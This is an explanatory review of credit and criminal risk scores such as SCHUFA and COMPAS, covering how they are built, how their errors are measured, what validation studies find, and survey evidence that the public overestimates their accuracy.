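# Public expectations of accuracy in profiling and scoring systems, and the evidence on overtrust in automated scores

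## What a score says about a person, and how its errors are counted

Profiling means using recorded data about a person to infer or predict something about them. Many profiling systems produce a score, a number or category that expresses how likely the person is to do something or where they rank among others. Banks use scores when deciding on loans, and probation departments use them when deciding how closely to supervise an offender. Employers use them to sort applicants, welfare agencies to look for fraudulent claims, and child protection services to choose which reports of harm to investigate. The German credit agency SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people. That is nearly the country's whole adult population, as the federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, notes in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026).

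Every such score is a forecast, and some forecasts are wrong. The public may expect fewer errors than occur, and people who use scores to make decisions about others may rely on them too heavily. The evidence on such overreliance is mixed. In many experiments people follow wrong advice, but researchers who study courts and welfare offices often find that judges and caseworkers disregard scores. Some of this conflict arises because researchers use "accuracy", "trust" and "reliance" for several different quantities, and readers easily mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

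### From records to a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA's credit score, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) described credit scoring as the automated calculation of the probability that a person will be able to meet future payments. Courts, prisons and probation departments in the United States use a comparable system, COMPAS, to estimate the chance that a person will reoffend.

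SCHUFA and COMPAS scores both start from recorded data. SCHUFA uses past payment defaults, the number and type of a person's credit contracts, credit activity in the last twelve months and the length of the credit history. It does not store nationality, ethnic origin or data from social networks. *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study* (Lansing, 2012) lists six inputs for the version of COMPAS used in New York State: age at first arrest, age at assessment, the number of arrests per year since the first one, and three scales covering criminal involvement, problems with education and work, and substance abuse.

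Before building a model from such data, developers have to decide what it should predict. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of an employer who wants software to find good employees and must decide whether that means the ones who sell the most or the ones who are never late. New York chose to predict any new arrest for a felony or misdemeanour within two years of the start of probation. Someone who reoffends but isn't arrested is therefore recorded as a success. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, point to the same gap in official reoffending statistics generally. All the error counts discussed below are based on comparisons with records of this kind, which may be incomplete.

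The next step is the statistical model. New York's COMPAS scale rests on logistic regression, and so did SCHUFA's earlier scores. The developer takes past cases with a known outcome and looks for the weights that fit them best in the equation

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ)),

where the x are the recorded facts, the b are their weights, a is a constant and p is the probability of the outcome. The result describes a group. SCHUFA explained its earlier procedure as assigning a person to a statistical group of people who had similar entries in the past. If p is 5 percent, then about five in a hundred people with records like these will default, and the model gives no way of picking out which five. COMPAS's developers have likewise stated, as Rebitschek and colleagues note, that they designed the scales to identify risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals.

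Users rarely see the probability itself. SCHUFA's new score runs from 100 to 999 points, and anyone can calculate it by adding up the points for twelve criteria. A person with no recorded payment disruptions receives 264 points, according to the law firm PwC Legal. Having few inquiries from retailers, telephone companies and other firms outside banking earns up to 99 points. SCHUFA gives the maximum for none or one in the past twelve months, and the minimum for four or more.

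COMPAS ranks a person against a norm group of other offenders, converting the raw result into a decile from 1 to 10. For a person with a decile of 4, some 60 percent of the norm group look riskier and 30 percent less risky. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, compares the method in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) with the way insurers estimate a driver's accident risk. Lansing found that 42.6 percent of New York probationers with a decile of 8 had a new arrest within two years, far below the 80 percent that an 8 might suggest. The rank also depends on the norm group. Northpointe warns that if the group consisted of highly violent offenders, a low decile for violence would not necessarily indicate a low risk.

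A threshold, the score above which a system flags a person, turns the number into a label. COMPAS's general reoffending scale has two cut points, which make deciles 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". SCHUFA's best label, "outstanding", starts at 776 points, according to the expatriate guide Expatica. The label depends on the cut points as well as the person. PATTERN is the reoffending score for federal prisoners in the United States. On its general scale, a man with 53 points is "medium" and a woman with 53 points is "high", according to the Federal Bureau of Prisons (*Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3*). Those 53 points may not correspond to the same probability for men and women, and nobody could tell what the number implies without the cut points.

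A person's label can change while their behaviour stays the same, as some German consumers found when SCHUFA changed its method. From March to May 2026, vzbv collected complaints from people whose label had dropped, in one case from "outstanding" to "acceptable", although they saw no change in their finances or payment habits. One man with over 300,000 euros at hand and no debts had a score of 695. The federation picked these cases because they were striking, and it cautions that they don't show how common such drops are.

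The last step is the decision. New York combines the reoffending decile with a second decile for violence in a grid, where each cell has a recommended level of supervision. Officers may override the recommendation, but Lansing found that they did so in only 1 percent of cases. SCHUFA has maintained that the lender alone assesses the risk and that a score by itself is never sufficient reason to refuse a contract. The CJEU looked at how lenders use the score. According to vzbv's summary of the ruling, if the score plays a decisive part in whether a person gets a contract, the scoring itself counts as an automated decision and the person has a right to human review.

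### Counting the errors

A false positive is a person the system wrongly flags, and a false negative is a person it wrongly leaves unflagged. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Both depend on the threshold for flagging someone. The case numbers and arrest rates in Lansing's tables imply that New York's scale has a sensitivity of about 54 percent and a specificity of about 76 percent if only "high" counts as a flag. If "medium" counts as well, the same data and model give a sensitivity of about 82 percent and a specificity of about 47 percent. Choosing a threshold means deciding how many wrongly flagged people to accept for each reoffender found, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, call the choice normative rather than empirical.

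Researchers mostly use the AUC ("area under the curve") to compare systems without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. New York's scale reached 0.71, which means that if we randomly picked one probationer who had a new arrest and one who did not, the first would have the higher score about 71 times in 100. This does not make the scale "71 percent accurate", because in practice probation officers are not given pairs of people in which one is certain to reoffend.

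Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives a group of people a 10 percent risk, close to 10 percent of them should go on to reoffend. Calibration and AUC can come apart completely. A system that gave every New York probationer the average risk of 34 percent would be perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole and useless for telling its members apart, with an AUC of 0.5. Good calibration overall can also hide errors in subgroups. Lansing reports that actual and expected arrest rates lay close together across the ten deciles, but that the scale substantially overestimated the risk for people from their mid-forties on. (Her expected rates came from a model fitted to the same cases, so the close match is a weaker test than it looks.)

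The percentage of correct predictions, the measure most people would use first, is the least informative when the outcome is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of a population in which fewer than 5 percent reoffend. A model that never predicts reoffending would be right more than 95 percent of the time without identifying a single reoffender. Even when the outcome is fairly common, the percentage can make a score look more useful than it is. Flagging New York's "high" group gives the right answer for about 69 percent of probationers, compared with 66 percent for flagging nobody.

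How common the outcome is in the group under assessment is the base rate. It matters most for the figure that a flagged person cares about, the positive predictive value, or PPV: the share of flagged people who are true cases. By Bayes' rule,

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

Suppose a system's sensitivity and specificity are both 80 percent, which is better than New York's scale achieves at either threshold. The table applies this system to 1,000 people in two settings. The base rates come from Rebitschek and colleagues, who use 2.1 percent for defaulting on credit within a year in Germany and 30.6 percent for reoffending within four years in a study of COMPAS.

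| Per 1,000 people | Credit default (2.1%) | Reoffending (30.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 21 | 306 |
| True cases flagged | 17 | 245 |
| True cases missed | 4 | 61 |
| Non-cases wrongly flagged | 196 | 139 |
| All people flagged | 213 | 384 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 64% |
| Correct predictions overall | 80% | 80% |
| Correct predictions if nobody is flagged | 97.9% | 69.4% |

A developer could truthfully advertise this system as 80 percent accurate in both settings. Yet it is right about only about one in twelve of the borrowers it flags, compared with nearly two in three of the offenders. The difference comes entirely from the number of people in each group who would not do what the system predicts. When 979 out of 1,000 borrowers would repay, even a modest rate of false alarms means that far more people are wrongly flagged than would default.

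*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), an analysis for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that COMPAS's predictions of reoffending were correct 61 percent of the time, but its predictions of violent reoffending were correct only 20 percent of the time. This may be because violent reoffending is much rarer, and predictions that an event will happen tend to be wrong more often when the event is rare. The comparison is imperfect, since COMPAS uses a separate scale for violence.

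A flag with a low PPV can still be informative, and acting on it can be rational. In the credit example, a flagged person is almost four times as likely to default as the average borrower. There are 196 good borrowers among the flagged for every 17 bad ones, so a lender who cares only about profit does better to refuse them all if one default costs more than about twelve times what a good loan earns. The lender can do this without believing that any particular applicant will default. A person who sees only the word "flagged", however, might well assume, wrongly, that most of these applicants will default.

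### Expectation, trust, reliance and outcome

Whether people trust scores too much is several separate questions, each of which needs its own kind of study. Surveys can measure how often people expect a score to be wrong, if they ask for numbers. Rebitschek and colleagues asked Germans to imagine 100 people who are actually insolvent and to estimate how many of them SCHUFA mistakenly assesses as solvent. The answer is an estimate of the false negative rate. Researchers can compare it with the rate found in a validation study, which checks scores against what people later did. People overtrust a score, in the sense of believing it to be more accurate than it is, if their estimate is lower than the measured rate. Rebitschek and colleagues found this in most of their respondents.

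Trust is an attitude, a willingness to count on the score, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales. It does not follow directly from how accurate people expect the score to be. A person may expect a score to be wrong one time in five and still trust it more than a tired official. High expectations can even undermine trust. Rebitschek and colleagues suggest that people who expect near-perfection may turn away from a system when it falls short.

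Reliance is what people do with the score. In experiments, researchers measure it by comparing participants' judgements before and after they see the score, or by comparing participants who see the score with those who don't. In field studies, they count overrides, which are decisions that depart from what the score or its recommendation implies. People can rely on a score without trusting it. Zuiderveen Borgesius mentions officials who "rubber-stamp" a recommendation because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise, and others who follow it to reduce their own responsibility.

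The outcome is whether the score makes decisions better or worse. Measuring it requires comparing decisions made with and without the score, and knowing what happened to the people concerned. A validation study cannot settle this, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi insist in their review of risk assessment in criminal courts. A tool may predict well but no better than the judges, or it may predict better than they do and still fail to improve their decisions when they receive it as advice. Reports on individual cases can show that a wrong score harmed someone, but not how often this happens.

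Overreliance means following a score when it is wrong, or giving it more weight than its accuracy warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over other information, which can lead to errors of commission or omission. A caseworker who stops a legitimate benefit because of a false fraud flag, despite contrary evidence in the file, makes an error of commission. An error of omission occurs when a caseworker overlooks signs of danger to a child because the system raised no flag. Errors of omission are harder to detect because there is no recorded advice that the caseworker could have followed. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm, and algorithm aversion means giving it less weight for that reason. Neither is necessarily an error, since the extra weight or the suspicion may be justified.

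Following a score often is not in itself overreliance. If a caseworker's own yes-or-no judgements are right 65 times in 100, a score is right 80 times in 100, and she cannot tell which scores are wrong, her best policy is to follow every score and never override one. To show overreliance, a researcher would have to examine the 20 wrong scores and whether she had information that should have made her doubt them. Agreement between the caseworker and the score is also a poor measure of the score's influence. If her errors and the score's are independent, the two will agree in 59 cases out of 100 even if she never looks at it.

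The same holds when people adjust their own estimate toward a score. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average weights each in inverse proportion to its error variance. When the error variance of the person's estimate is twice that of the score, the person is right to move two thirds of the way toward the score.

People who often override scores may still rely on them too much. If 20 of 100 scores are wrong, a caseworker who overrides 30 may have overridden only correct ones and followed all 20 wrong ones. Overrides also don't prove aversion to scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges may see things missing from the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. Judges may also weigh deterrence or retribution, which forecasts of reoffending don't cover.

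## How accurate the scores are in validation studies

How much weight a score deserves depends on how often it is wrong, which validation studies measure. Many published studies concern crime, and reviewers disagree about how good the results are. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) examined 11 studies of six tools that American courts use when deciding whether to release someone before trial, and rated the tools' accuracy as mostly "good to excellent". *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) examined 36 studies of sentencing tools and rated their performance as poor to moderate.

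The numbers behind these verdicts overlap. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for the pretrial tools, and Fazel and colleagues found AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75 in the 16 studies they considered most reliable. Much of the disagreement is probably about words. Under the labels common in this field, as listed in the R Street Institute's *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*, an AUC is "good" from 0.64 and "excellent" from 0.71. An "excellent" tool can therefore still rank 29 out of 100 random pairs wrongly. Fazel and colleagues did not use such labels because researchers set different cutoffs and because the accuracy a tool needs depends on its use.

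### Who measured what

The 16 studies each had more than 500 participants, and none had a developer of the tool as an author. Small studies and developers' own studies typically reported higher AUCs. Four of the 11 sentencing tools in the review had no independent validation.

Fazel and colleagues judged 14 of the 16 studies to be at high risk of bias. Ten American studies, for example, usually drew on crime records from only one state, so they counted a person who reoffended in another state as not having reoffended. The reviewers concede that their checklist comes from medicine and may be too strict for research on crime.

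The AUC of 0.68 that Rebitschek and colleagues use for COMPAS comes from a study of 2,328 probationers by Brennan, Dieterich and Ehret (2009). Rebitschek and colleagues call this source independent, but that is doubtful. Fazel and colleagues count only one large independent study of COMPAS, and their comments on its methods show that they mean a different study, of 25,009 parolees, so they must have classed the 2009 study as the developers' own.

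The best-known accuracy figure for German credit scores comes from SCHUFA itself, which reported an AUC of 0.81 for its 2019 bank score. SCHUFA also states that independent external experts have confirmed how well its procedures separate good risks from bad ones. The 2019 figure is becoming outdated because SCHUFA is replacing its six industry scores, including the bank score, with a new score that runs from 100 to 999. It expects around half of its corporate customers to have switched by the end of 2026.

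### From AUC to error rates

An AUC does not tell people how often a system gets someone like them wrong. Translating it into error rates takes an assumption about how the scores are distributed. Suppose that the scores of true cases and non-cases follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the user picks the threshold at which both error rates are the same. Each error rate is then

error rate = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2),

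where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. New York's version of COMPAS offers a check. For its AUC of 0.71 the formula gives 35 percent. A straight line between the scale's two actual thresholds also reaches the point of equal error rates at about 35 percent.

| Score | Predicts | AUC | Source of the AUC | Wrongly flagged per 100 non-cases, and missed per 100 true cases |
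|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCL-R (psychopathy checklist) | Reoffending | 0.62 | Independent studies, pooled | 41 |
| LSI-R (widely used in sentencing and probation) | Reoffending | 0.64 | Independent studies, pooled | 40 |
| Static-99 | Sexual reoffending | 0.66 | Independent studies, pooled | 39 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 0.68 | Developers, apparently | 37 |
| COMPAS, New York | Reoffending | 0.71 | Lansing | 35 |
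| PCRA (US federal supervision) | Reoffending | 0.73 | Independent studies, pooled | 33 |
| SCHUFA bank score, 2019 | Credit default | 0.81 | SCHUFA | 27 |

The public's expectations can be judged against these approximate error rates. Rebitschek and colleagues used a simpler method, approximating the curve behind the AUC with two straight lines. This implies error rates of 19 percent for SCHUFA and 32 percent for COMPAS, which are too low if the bell curves are closer to the truth.

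SCHUFA's lead in accuracy over the criminal risk scores may be partly due to the wider range of people it scores, from adults with clean credit records to people with several defaults. COMPAS scores only people who already have a criminal case, and people who resemble each other are harder to rank.

When the predicted outcome is rare, a flagged person is less likely to be a true case. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) reports that typically fewer than 1 to 3 percent of released defendants are rearrested for a violent crime before trial. If the rate is 2 percent, 20 of every 1,000 defendants will be rearrested for violence. A tool with an AUC of 0.73 could flag about 13 of those 20, along with about 323 of the other 980, so only about 4 percent of the people flagged would be true cases.

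Critics of these tools argue that violence before trial is too rare to predict. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin reply that the tools predict it much better than chance. Both sides have a point. In the example, flagged defendants are twice as likely as the average defendant to be rearrested for violence, which could justify a reminder call or a supervision meeting. But it is a poor reason to detain them, because 24 of the 25 people detained would not have been rearrested for violence.

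### Probabilities that are off, and errors that fall unevenly

Few validation studies check whether a tool's probabilities are right. Only two of the 36 that Fazel and colleagues reviewed reported calibration, and both concerned Static-99. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. If the excess was the same at every level of risk, about 5 percent of men with a predicted risk of 10 percent reoffended. In the other study the ratio was 1.3, and the margin of error included perfect calibration.

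An AUC does not reveal such errors. Fazel and colleagues point out that even a tool with a perfect AUC could attach the wrong probabilities to its categories. They also cite research showing that the PCRA, which has the highest pooled AUC of the criminal risk scores in the table, was poorly calibrated for women and for younger and older people.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have the same weakness when people use them as risk scorers. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested 16 of them on prediction tasks built from United States census data, without first training them on examples of the task. According to the summary in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Evaluating LLMs as risk scores*, the models' scores carried a strong predictive signal, but their probabilities were widely miscalibrated. Models further trained to follow instructions gave overconfident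 scores, while those without that training overestimated how uncertain the outcomes were. This matters for overtrust because most people use the instruction-trained kind. The tasks came from census records, so the results do not show how well these models would predict reoffending or loan defaults.

Average accuracy can also hide differences between groups. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the article that accompanied ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. It reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and more often mislabelled white defendants as low risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis, and Desmarais, Monahan and Austin list several later studies that found it flawed. In their review of pretrial tools, Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues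 found that accuracy was generally similar across racial and ethnic groups, although it was notably lower for defendants of colour in three comparisons.

Part of this dispute arises because, when groups have different base rates, an imperfect score cannot give a flag the same meaning in each group and also have equal false positive and false negative rates. Suppose 50 percent of one group and 35 percent of another are rearrested, and a score has a sensitivity of 60 percent and a positive predictive value of 60 percent in both. A flagged person then has a 60 percent chance of rearrest in either group. But per 1,000 people, the score wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who are not rearrested in the first group and 140 of the 650 in the second, giving false positive rates of 40 and 22 percent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that validation studies mostly check whether flags mean the same across groups,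 and that comparing error rates might have led to a different verdict.

### Why better models have not helped much

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the evidence that machine learning makes criminal risk scores more accurate than older methods as mixed. One reason they suggest is that the usual inputs, such as age, criminal history and employment, are few and simple. Machine learning helps most with data like images, sound or text, where complicated patterns are more common. They found only one advanced machine learning system in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

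The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020, tested whether richer data would make predictions more accurate. The organisers used a long-running study of American children, with thousands of facts about each of more than 4,000 families, recorded from the child's birth to age nine. They asked research teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and a caregiver losing a job. Teams could see the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest. The organisers measured accuracy by R², which is 0 for a model that predicts the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect model.

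The best predictions from the 160 teams with valid submissions had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well. These figures are hard to compare with the AUCs of deployed scores, which look better. For an event that happens to 6 percent of families, an R² of 0.05 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.75 under the bell-curve assumption used above. A score can therefore rank people about as well as the best sentencing tools and still leave 95 percent of the variation in their outcomes unexplained.

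To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They divide prediction error into two parts. The first arises because a model has too few cases to learn the true pattern, and more cases would reduce it. The second remains however many cases there are, because families with identical records go on to lead different lives. Some of these differences come from events after the last survey, and others from things the survey never asked about or measured only roughly. A credit bureau or a court faces the same problem, usually with far fewer facts about each person.

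### Outcomes nobody sees

The gaps in crime records can distort these figures in either direction. Some people counted as wrongly flagged did reoffend but weren't caught, so the share of correct flags may be higher than it looks. But the police don't watch everyone equally, and a score may partly predict who attracts their attention. If a city hires more officers, rearrests can rise without any change in behaviour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more confidence in studies that predict missed court dates, which courts record themselves. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin recommend checking scores against convictions, filed charges and people's own reports as well as arrests.

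A second gap arises because decisions determine which outcomes researchers can observe. Nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have committed a crime if released. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with the same score, releases 60 and detains 40, and 12 of the 60 are rearrested. A researcher might assume that the detained defendants would also have been rearrested at a rate of 20 percent, for a total of 20 rearrests. But if the judge detained them because of something missing from the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom, their true rate might be 50 percent. The total would then be 32, and the score would understate the danger of releasing the whole group.

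Lenders have the same problem because they can't observe whether the people they turn away would have repaid. If a lender refuses everyone with a bad score, the remaining borrowers are more alike, and the score may appear worse at ranking people than it would be among all applicants. If loan officers also refuse applicants for good reasons that the score misses, the score's worst mistakes never enter the data, and it may appear more accurate than it is.

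A tool that is accurate in one place may not be accurate in another. Many American courts and jails adopt a tool "off the shelf" from a jurisdiction with different laws, practices and people. The American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* calls the resulting loss of accuracy "predictive shrinkage". Accuracy can also fall over time, because a model is based on past cases and the law and the economy change.

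### Compared with unaided judgment

This evidence does not show that courts would do better without scores. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin argue that scores should be compared with unaided human judgment rather than with perfection. Judges have to assess risk anyway, often within a few minutes, and a tool with an AUC of 0.65 is an improvement if the judge alone would reach 0.60.

Researchers disagree about whether statistical tools are more accurate than judges and other experts. Fazel and colleagues cite a 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues as evidence that tools are typically more accurate than unstructured human judgment. Rebitschek and colleagues cite the same meta-analysis, together with a later one, as evidence that algorithms do not outperform experts. Both readings are possible if the tools' average advantage is small.

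In the best-known study critical of COMPAS, Dressel and Farid (2018) gave untrained people recruited online short descriptions of defendants, asked them who would reoffend, and concluded that COMPAS did no better than they did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the participants probably did well because of the study's design. Participants learned immediately after each prediction whether they had been right, so they could adjust. Judges get no such feedback, and in later experiments without it, people predicted considerably less well. Participants in these experiments also saw only a few relevant facts in a uniform format, whereas a judge has to pick them out of police reports, victim statements and the defendant's demeanour. Dressel and Farid's result is therefore weak evidence that judges can match COMPAS, but it does suggest that a few simple facts are enough to predict much of what COMPAS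 can.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) provide the strongest evidence in favour of algorithms. They studied bail decisions, where according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, and trained a machine learning model on the same cases. To fill in the missing outcomes of detained defendants, they used the random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom were more lenient than others. The outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges show what happens when similar defendants, whom a strict judge would have detained, are released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, the researchers ran simulations under several assumptions about what the judges might have seen.

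In the simulation, following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent, or the number of people detained by up to 41.9 percent. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The gains came from defendants whom judges had misranked. Judges released people with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as people with a risk of 48 percent. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, treating high-risk people leniently if the charge was minor. Stricter judges drew their additional detainees from the whole range of risk, not only from the riskiest defendants. Even a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

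The model was built for research, and its success does not carry over to the scores that courts use. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared judges with the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score based on nine factors. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study found that the score's recommendations produced more errors about reoffending than the judges' own decisions, including more false positives. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the data of Kleinberg and colleagues with weaker assumptions about what judges want to achieve. He estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm make the decisions in which these mistakes occurred improved the results, but whether it should make all the decisions depended on how one weighs detention against crime.

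## What surveys find the public expects

Few surveys ask people how often they think a score is wrong. Most ask whether automated decisions are fair, acceptable or worrying, and those answers can't be compared with an error rate. Rebitschek and colleagues asked 3,086 people in Germany for numerical estimates, in what the researchers believe to be the first representative study of its kind. Their survey is the main evidence on whether the public expects too much.

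### The German survey

The respondents belonged to the Innovation Sample of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey whose interviewers question every household member aged 16 or over in person each year. An online panel would probably have missed many older people and people who avoid technology.

The interviewers first explained the two kinds of error, using a security scanner as an example. They then reminded respondents that SCHUFA's estimates help businesses and landlords decide who gets a loan, a flat or a phone contract. Respondents estimated how many of 100 insolvent people SCHUFA mistakenly assesses as solvent, and then gave the highest number of such mistakes they would accept. They also answered both questions about solvent people mistakenly assessed as insolvent.

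All respondents answered the questions about credit. The researchers also asked about predictions of whether an offender will reoffend, whether an applicant is suitable for a job, and whether someone with health insurance lives healthily. For these three predictions, they randomly assigned each respondent to questions about either computer programs or human experts. In the question about reoffending, they named COMPAS and asked about 100 offenders "actually at risk of recidivism" and 100 who are not.

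Respondents expected the programs to make roughly 20 to 30 errors per 100 people, with the lowest estimates for credit scoring, but would accept at most 5 to 7. Only a few believed that a program or an expert makes no errors.

Respondents expected about as many errors from experts as from computer programs. The clearest difference was for job applications, where they thought a program would overlook 4.6 fewer of every 100 suitable applicants than a personnel manager would. For healthy behaviour, they expected one or two more errors per 100 from the program than from an expert. So if Germans expect too much of COMPAS, it may be because they expect too much of anyone who predicts what people will do, and probably not because they consider computers special.

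### Do people really overestimate the scores?

Rebitschek and colleagues conclude that most people underestimate the systems' errors. They combined each respondent's two estimates into a single accuracy figure and compared it with the system's published AUC, allowing a margin of about five points either way. By this standard, 61 percent of respondents overestimated the accuracy of COMPAS and 24.9 percent underestimated it. For SCHUFA, 45.5 percent overestimated it and 33 percent underestimated it, so those who overestimated were the largest group but not a majority.

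The averages further weaken the conclusion. Respondents' answers implied a mean accuracy of 0.75 for COMPAS, whose AUC is 0.68. For SCHUFA's credit score, the implied mean was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 SCHUFA reports, partly because the underestimates were more extreme than the overestimates.

But this comparison is too lenient, because the two figures measure different things. The curve behind an AUC plots a system's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. A respondent who names one pair of error rates fixes a single point on that graph. Rebitschek and colleagues joined the point to the two ends of the curve with straight lines and took the area underneath. For a false positive rate x and a sensitivity y, this area is

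xy/2 + (1 − x)(1 + y)/2 = (1 + y − x)/2 = (sensitivity + specificity)/2.

The published AUC is the area under the whole curve, which lies above the straight lines. Someone who described a system's errors perfectly would therefore get a figure below its AUC, and might count as underestimating it.

A fairer benchmark is the highest average of sensitivity and specificity that each system can reach. Rebitschek and colleagues did not calculate this. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, it is about 0.63 for COMPAS and 0.73 for SCHUFA, reached at the balanced threshold, where both error rates are equal.

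| | SCHUFA | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Published AUC | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Mean accuracy implied by respondents' estimates | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Highest accuracy the system reaches on the same measure (approximate) | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Errors per 100 that respondents would accept | 5 to 7 | 5 to 7 |
| Errors per 100 that respondents expect, both kinds averaged | 20 | 25 |
| Errors per 100 at the balanced threshold (approximate) | 27 | 37 |

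On this measure, the average respondent overestimated SCHUFA's accuracy by about 7 points and COMPAS's by about 12. The share of respondents who overestimated each system also changes. The 67 percent who were not classed as underestimating SCHUFA all gave answers that implied an accuracy of at least 0.76, which is more than the score reaches at any threshold. For COMPAS, 75 percent gave answers that implied at least 0.63.

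These results depend on the bell curves and on an AUC that SCHUFA itself reported. If that AUC is too high, people overestimate the score's accuracy by even more. For COMPAS, part of the overestimate may come from the wording of the question. An offender can be "at risk" and never reoffend, and Rebitschek and colleagues suspect that respondents would have expected more errors if asked about actual reoffending.

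It is also doubtful that many Germans had a view about COMPAS, an American system. They may have had one rough idea of how often such predictions fail and applied it to every system, a possibility Rebitschek and colleagues cannot rule out. Respondents did expect COMPAS to be less accurate than SCHUFA, but only by 5 points, when the real difference on the same measure is about 10. If people reason this way, they will overestimate the accuracy of weak scores the most and might underestimate that of a very good one. Their idea may have changed since the survey, which was done before chatbots were widely used.

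Compared with people whose estimates were about right, those who overestimated accuracy had more often completed college. For COMPAS, they were also five years younger on average, and more of them worked full time. Underestimators had less formal education, had more often been unemployed in the past ten years, and had lower household incomes, by about 500 euros a month for SCHUFA and 300 for COMPAS. These differences do not show that poorer and less educated people are badly informed about credit scores, because someone whose answers implied an accuracy of 0.73 for SCHUFA counted as an underestimator, although that answer is right on the corrected measure.

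### How many errors people would accept

The scores make far more errors than the limit of 5 to 7 per 100. A score would need an AUC of about 0.99 for both error rates to fall to 6 percent, again assuming bell curves.

It is unclear how literally to take this limit. Respondents weren't told of any downside to avoiding errors, so they had little reason to accept many. The interviewers always asked about expected errors first, which may have led respondents to give a lower number for acceptable errors. People who expected more errors accepted more, up to about 20 per 100, which suggests that many respondents adjusted their limit to what they thought was normal.

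For credit scoring, respondents accepted slightly more false positives than false negatives. This is odd, because about 98 percent of people in Germany pay their debts and can only be victims of a false positive. Rebitschek and colleagues suggest that people fear harm to the economy more than harm to themselves.

Few respondents probably worked out what their limits imply. On average, they would let SCHUFA wrongly flag 58 of every 979 reliable borrowers if it caught 20 of the 21 who default. Only 26 percent of the people flagged would then be defaulters. Rebitschek and colleagues report 63 percent because they calculated the figure for each respondent before averaging, which gives anyone who accepts no false positives a figure of 100 percent. With the error rates that respondents expect, about 20 per 100 of either kind, the share falls to 8 percent, as in the earlier credit example. Nobody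 asked them how many of 100 people with a bad score will default, and their expectations may be least accurate on that question.

Surveys about error rates are still rare. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports that research on how people perceive different kinds of error is limited. One recent exception is *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025), which surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland about software that searches passengers' booking data for possible terrorists and serious criminals. It estimated that Finns consider it justifiable to flag 14.7 percent of innocent air passengers and 9.7 percent of innocent sea passengers for the sake of safety, although a flagged passenger faces the same consequences in both cases.

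Those rates are very high for a system that screens so many people. Wernick and colleagues cite an estimate that a system with 99.9 percent accuracy would flag 500,000 innocent passengers a year in the European Union. At a false positive rate of 14.7 percent, it would flag more than 70 million. Wernick and colleagues think Finns' high trust in the authorities may explain the result, but they also wonder whether people can take account of harm to others.

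Finns thus tolerated roughly twice as many false positives as Germans did. This may be because the Finnish question presented them as a trade-off with public safety, or because a further check by the authorities seems less serious than a refused loan or parole. The question covered only what Finns find legitimate, so the result does not show that they expect more errors.

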